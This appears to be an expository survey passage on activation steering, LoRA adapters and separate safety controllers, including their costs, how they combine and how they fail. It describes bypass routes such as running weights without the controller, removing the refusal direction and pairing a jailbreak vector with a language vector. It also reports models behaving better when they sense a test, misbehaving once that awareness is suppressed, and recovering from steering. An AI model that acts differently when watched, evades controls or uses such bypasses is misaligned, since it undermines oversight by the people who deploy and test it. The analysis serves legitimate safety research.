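1. Fine-tuning a model for a new purpose overwrites abilities it already has.
2. Modelling language and obeying commands are different tasks, which one network can't do equally well.
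3. An operator can inspect a separate controller, switch it off and combine it with others.
4. If the model's weights don't change, its safeguards don't either.

The claims about overwriting and about separate tasks come from Brown and colleagues. A safety case has to add the other two.

### Lost abilities

Fine-tuning often damages a model's other abilities, and freezing the original weights doesn't prevent this. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights frozen, to make a model report when someone has injected a steering vector. Although half of the training data were ordinary instructions, included to preserve general ability, Gemma 2 9B's score on school maths problems (GSM8K) fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Qwen models lost less.

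Gemma's weights did not change, but a user receives the output of the weights and the LoRA together. Multiplying the LoRA by a number below 1 restored some of the lost ability.

| LoRA strength s | Maths (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Injections detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13.0% | 51.1% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 33.2% | 58.0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 66.5% | 67.0% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 78.1% | 70.9% | 43% |
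| 0 | 82.8% | 73.9% | 0% |

Freezing the weights therefore makes the loss reversible but doesn't prevent it. A developer who retrains every weight can also reverse the loss by keeping a copy of the original weights, and can adjust the strength of the change by scaling the difference between the two copies, as one would scale a LoRA. The separate controller just takes much less storage.

### What the No Free Lunch theorems say

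Brown and colleagues took the claim about separate tasks from the "No Free Lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. The best known of these concerns procedures that search for a good option among a finite number. A function f gives each option a score, and a procedure a tries m different options and records their scores, d. For any two procedures a₁ and a₂,

Σ_f P(d given f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d given f, m, a₂),

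where the sum runs over every possible function f. Averaged over all possible problems, no procedure beats any other. Suppose two boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, which gives four arrangements. Opening the left box first finds a 1 immediately in two of the four, and so does opening the right box first.

The theorem does not establish whether one network can do two particular jobs. It compares search procedures, not the functions a trained network can represent. The equality holds only if every function counts equally, including those whose scores are pure noise. Language and commands are highly structured problems with a lot in common, since the commands are text.

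The argument that no single network could do both tasks well would also rule out GPT-2 with an NPI attached, because the two form one larger network with some of its weights frozen. Unfreezing the frozen weights could only widen the range of functions this network can compute, though training might not find the best of them.

A weaker version of the claim is that predicting text and acting as an assistant sometimes call for different outputs. After "What is the capital of France?", a model of web text might reasonably predict another quiz question, while an assistant should answer "Paris". But one network can do both if the input indicates which is wanted, and chat formats do this by marking where the assistant's answer begins.

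In 2020, Brown and colleagues considered GPT-3 poorly suited to goal-oriented text because it was a predictive model. Developers have since turned such predictors into assistants by training them further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes pretraining followed by fine-tuning, and the resulting network solved 95.5% of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning may well have made it worse at predicting raw web text, but that matters little for an assistant. Some separate controllers now learn from a model's ability to follow instructions. PSR and DIAL, for example, are both trained to imitate what the frozen model does when it receives a written instruction.

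### Who can switch a controller off

An operator can switch off an NPI by not applying its corrections. An operator can also switch off an unmerged LoRA or a learned prompt, so this advantage isn't specific to activation injection.

A developer can offer the same model with or without certain safeguards, as with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. In Fable 5, which is for general use, classifiers detect requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology and can pass them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted partners get Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. These classifiers aren't learned controllers in the strict sense, but they involve a similar trade-off between safety and performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered the fallback to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared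 with 88.0% for Mythos 5.

Anyone who holds the weights can also run the model without the controller. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Users of an open-weight model already have the weights and can choose not to load the controller. Removing the refusal direction also disables much of the safety training inside the weights, but this takes more work than leaving out a controller.

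### What an inspector can learn

Separating the controller from the model lets an operator log every correction and run the same prompt with and without the correction. Working out what a correction means is harder. The NPI for GPT-2 small passes everything through a layer of 25 numbers, but none of them has a label, so the layer's small size doesn't explain what a correction means.

The tests of harmful compliance showed that even for a steering vector, the simplest case, the examples used to build it do not reliably predict its effects, so an inspector still has to measure what the controller does.

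### Combining several controllers

Researchers usually combine steering vectors by adding them. According to *ORBIT* (2026), this is unstable because the vectors differ in length and often point partly towards or away from one another. In one layer of the model the paper examined, the cosine similarity was −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic".

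If v₁ and v₂ have lengths a and b and cosine similarity c, their sum reaches a distance of

a + bc

along the direction of v₁. With both lengths equal to 1, "concise" keeps only 0.55 of its intended push when "expert" is added, while "casual" gets 1.46 when "empathetic" is added. If the "expert" vector is three times as long, the push towards "concise" becomes 1 − 1.35 = −0.35, so the combined vector makes the model less concise.

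*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) includes a method that first removes the second vector's component along the first. When the "concise" and "expert" vectors each have length 1, this restores the push towards "concise" to 1. But the push along the original "expert" direction falls from 0.55 to −0.45 + (1 − 0.45²) ≈ 0.35, so the method preserves whichever trait comes first by weakening the other.

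The experimental results fit this geometry. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that adding steering vectors works reliably when they are nearly perpendicular and each has a suitable layer and strength. One pair that combined well was a language vector and a jailbreak vector, which is bad for safety. *SYNC* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which combined vectors always steered less reliably than single ones. Some behaviours disappeared, and some combinations made the model's output collapse. Injecting each vector at a different layer worked better.

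Controllers of different kinds may interfere less with each other. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), a toolkit for building such combinations, paired a method that edits the model's internal state with one that acts on its output. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the pair could give a better balance of truthful and informative answers than either method alone, but this is a single result on a very small model.

Controllers that read activations can also interfere with each other. If one edits layer 10 and another reads layer 20, the second receives activations unlike those it was trained on. A gate fitted to unedited activations could then open or close for the wrong prompts, so two controllers that passed their tests separately may not work together.

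### Unchanged weights with changed safeguards

The idea that fixed weights preserve a model's safeguards is the weakest part of the argument, since both steering vectors and LoRAs have weakened refusal without changing the underlying weights. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained a detection LoRA for a purpose unrelated to harmful requests, but it raised Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with 100 such requests from 1% to 23%. When they also injected a compliance vector, the model with the LoRA complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original model at every strength tested.

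Refusal is a result that the weights compute from activations, and a controller changes either the activations or the computation. A developer therefore has to test the model and controller together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an audit of this kind, with the safety classifiers switched on. Several measures of behaviour got slightly worse with these external safeguards, because after a fallback the conversation continued with a less well-aligned model.

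### Access, speed and many chips

The methods also differ in what they require from whoever runs the model.

| Method | Access needed to run it | Extra forward passes | Different control for each user in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Ordinary text input | None, but a longer context | Yes |
| Learned prompt | Input vectors (every layer, for a prefix) | None, but a longer context | Yes |
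| LoRA | Weights or layer outputs | None | Only while unmerged |
| Fixed steering vector | Activations at the edited layer | None | Yes, with one vector per user |
| NPI | Activations at every edited layer | About one per controlled token | Yes, if the NPI runs for each user |

Customers of a commercial model can usually send only text, which limits them to written prompts unless the developer offers more.

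Adding a fixed vector takes almost no extra computation. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 140 billion operations per token, and adding a vector of 8,192 numbers at one layer takes 8,192 more. The software is the difficult part, because such a model is usually too large for one chip, so operators split each layer's weights across several. They also discard most activations as soon as the next layer has used them.

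*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes a system built for this setting and applied to models of up to 70 billion weights. The system splits the model across four graphics processors and wraps chosen layers. The wrapper adds the steering vector during the normal forward pass, so the model needs no second run and can keep using its stored keys and values.

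Reading activations takes more memory than writing to them. For a 70-billion-weight model with 80 layers, storing one vector per layer for 1,500 tokens takes

1,500 × 8,192 × 80 ≈ 983 million numbers,

or about 2 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the fixed vector takes 16 kilobytes. A controller that reads only one or two layers avoids most of this, but an NPI would still need its second run.

### Steering in frontier developers' tests

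Anthropic has steered its own models mainly to check its safety tests. A model may behave well in a test because the text resembles a test, so researchers suppress the activations associated with being tested and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes such experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, in which researchers steered the model along evaluation-related features that had become more active during training.

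Anthropic subtracted three such vectors from Claude Mythos 5's activations in 200 simulated scenarios, at every layer and at about a hundredth of a typical activation's length. The clearest result came from a vector built from descriptions of agents that behave differently when watched. Subtracting it made the model less likely to mention being tested and more likely to misbehave, for instance by accepting claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. In many of the most affected cases, the model identified the problem in its written reasoning but then went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its final answer.

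The experiment also included five control vectors with no relevant meaning. One was the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The control vectors affected misbehaviour about as much as the main vector did, or less. Part of the increase may therefore come from disturbing the activations at all, rather than from suppressing the model's awareness of a test.

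Studies of open models also have mixed results. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* tested a model trained to use a particular Python notation only when the text suggested an evaluation. Adding a steering vector made it behave as it would in deployment. The experimenters had trained the model to behave differently in the two settings, so they knew the correct result. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering reasoning models towards test awareness made them carry out more harmful tasks when the tasks were hypothetical. The effect varied when the tasks were based on real data, and steering Qwen3 away from test awareness doubled the number of these harmful tasks it carried out.

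### A hidden controller in deployment

In June 2026, Anthropic briefly used controllers in a public model. In the original system card for Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic announced safeguards that would make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier AI. The safeguards would use "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", which includes adapters such as LoRA. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic and would not tell users when they were active.

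Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours, after a strongly negative reaction. Such requests now go visibly to another model or get blocked. The revised system card adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress, but that the launched version did not increase that distress.

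The episode complicates the claim that separate controllers are easy to inspect and switch off, because only Anthropic could do either. Users also had no way to tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. An operator that can apply a controller to three requests in 10,000 can use it to target safeguards narrowly, and can just as easily use it to hide them from users.

### Whether models detect or counteract steering

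Steering could also become less effective if models learn to recover from it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question, at a strength set so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off and started again while the steering vector was still active. In one case, it was asked about calculating probability while the vector pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly relevant explanation.

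With steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of its answers, while the four smaller models did so in under 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering. Instructing the 70B model to get back on track after going off topic raised its rate to 14.8%.

The model seems to restart mostly because of the text already written, so the restarts don't show that it detects the injection itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it restarted 7–13.5% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. However, the relevant text after a restart explained only about half of the later improvement, so something else also helps the model stay on topic. This tendency to return to the topic could counter an attacker's activation edits, but it could also undo a safety edit, because the model can't distinguish between them. A refusal vector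 may trigger it less, because a refusal is a relevant reply to a harmful request.

Detecting the vector directly takes training. Without it, the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested reported at most 8.1% of injections. After training on 500 concepts, the best model reported 95.5% of injections involving new concepts, with no false alarms. In their simplified analysis, how easy an edit is to detect depends on

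α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v),

where Σ measures how much activations normally vary in each direction. Suppose v has length 1 and α = 2. In a direction where the variance is 4, the result is 2 × √(1/4) = 1. In a direction where it is 0.04, the result is 2 × √25 = 10. Edits are easiest to detect where activations rarely vary, so the NPI's discriminator, which penalises unusual activations, might also make its edits harder to detect.

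Training models to detect steering didn't help them resist it. Injected vectors for wrong answers to factual questions succeeded more often in all five detection-trained models tested than in the original models. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong vectors often made the original models produce nonsense, which counted as a failure to steer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the intended wrong answer. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an online discussion, raises the possibility that future models will resist steering as well as recognise it. So far the evidence is limited to occasional recoveries in one large model.

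### A weak model's controller on a strong model

Suppose a developer trains a small safety controller X on the activations of GPT-2 small and attaches it to a model with 70 billion weights. The vectors don't fit, because one model uses 768 numbers per token and the other 8,192. Even models of equal width generally represent the same concept along different directions. The developer therefore needs a matrix M to translate the large model's activations for the controller, and a matrix N to translate the corrections back:

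h′ = h + N X(Mh).

M has only 768 rows, so at least 8,192 − 768 = 7,424 independent directions in the large model have no effect on Mh. The controller can't respond to anything that the large model represents only in those directions. Suppose h had just two coordinates, one for openly hostile wording and one for a harmful purpose that only the large model can detect. If M keeps only the first, a harmless request at (0.2, 0) and a disguised harmful one at (0.2, 3) both become 0.2, and X outputs the same correction for both.

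For a controller, knowing when to correct a model is harder than making the correction. A single refusal vector can make a 9-billion-weight model refuse almost everything, so a controller needn't be as capable as the model it stops. But detectors trained to read activations can miss vectors unlike those they were trained on. In Gemma 2 9B, Fonseca Rivera and Africa's detectors caught 64–96% of vectors whose cosine similarity to those from the training method was about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% of those at 0.29 or below.

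The obvious remedy is to train the controller on the large model's own activations, as WAS and the gated safety LoRA do. Those activations may contain a judgement that the small network could not make by itself, so the controller only has to read it out. But both methods learn from labelled prompts. If the people or programs supplying the labels can't recognise a harmful plan, the controller will learn to let it through.
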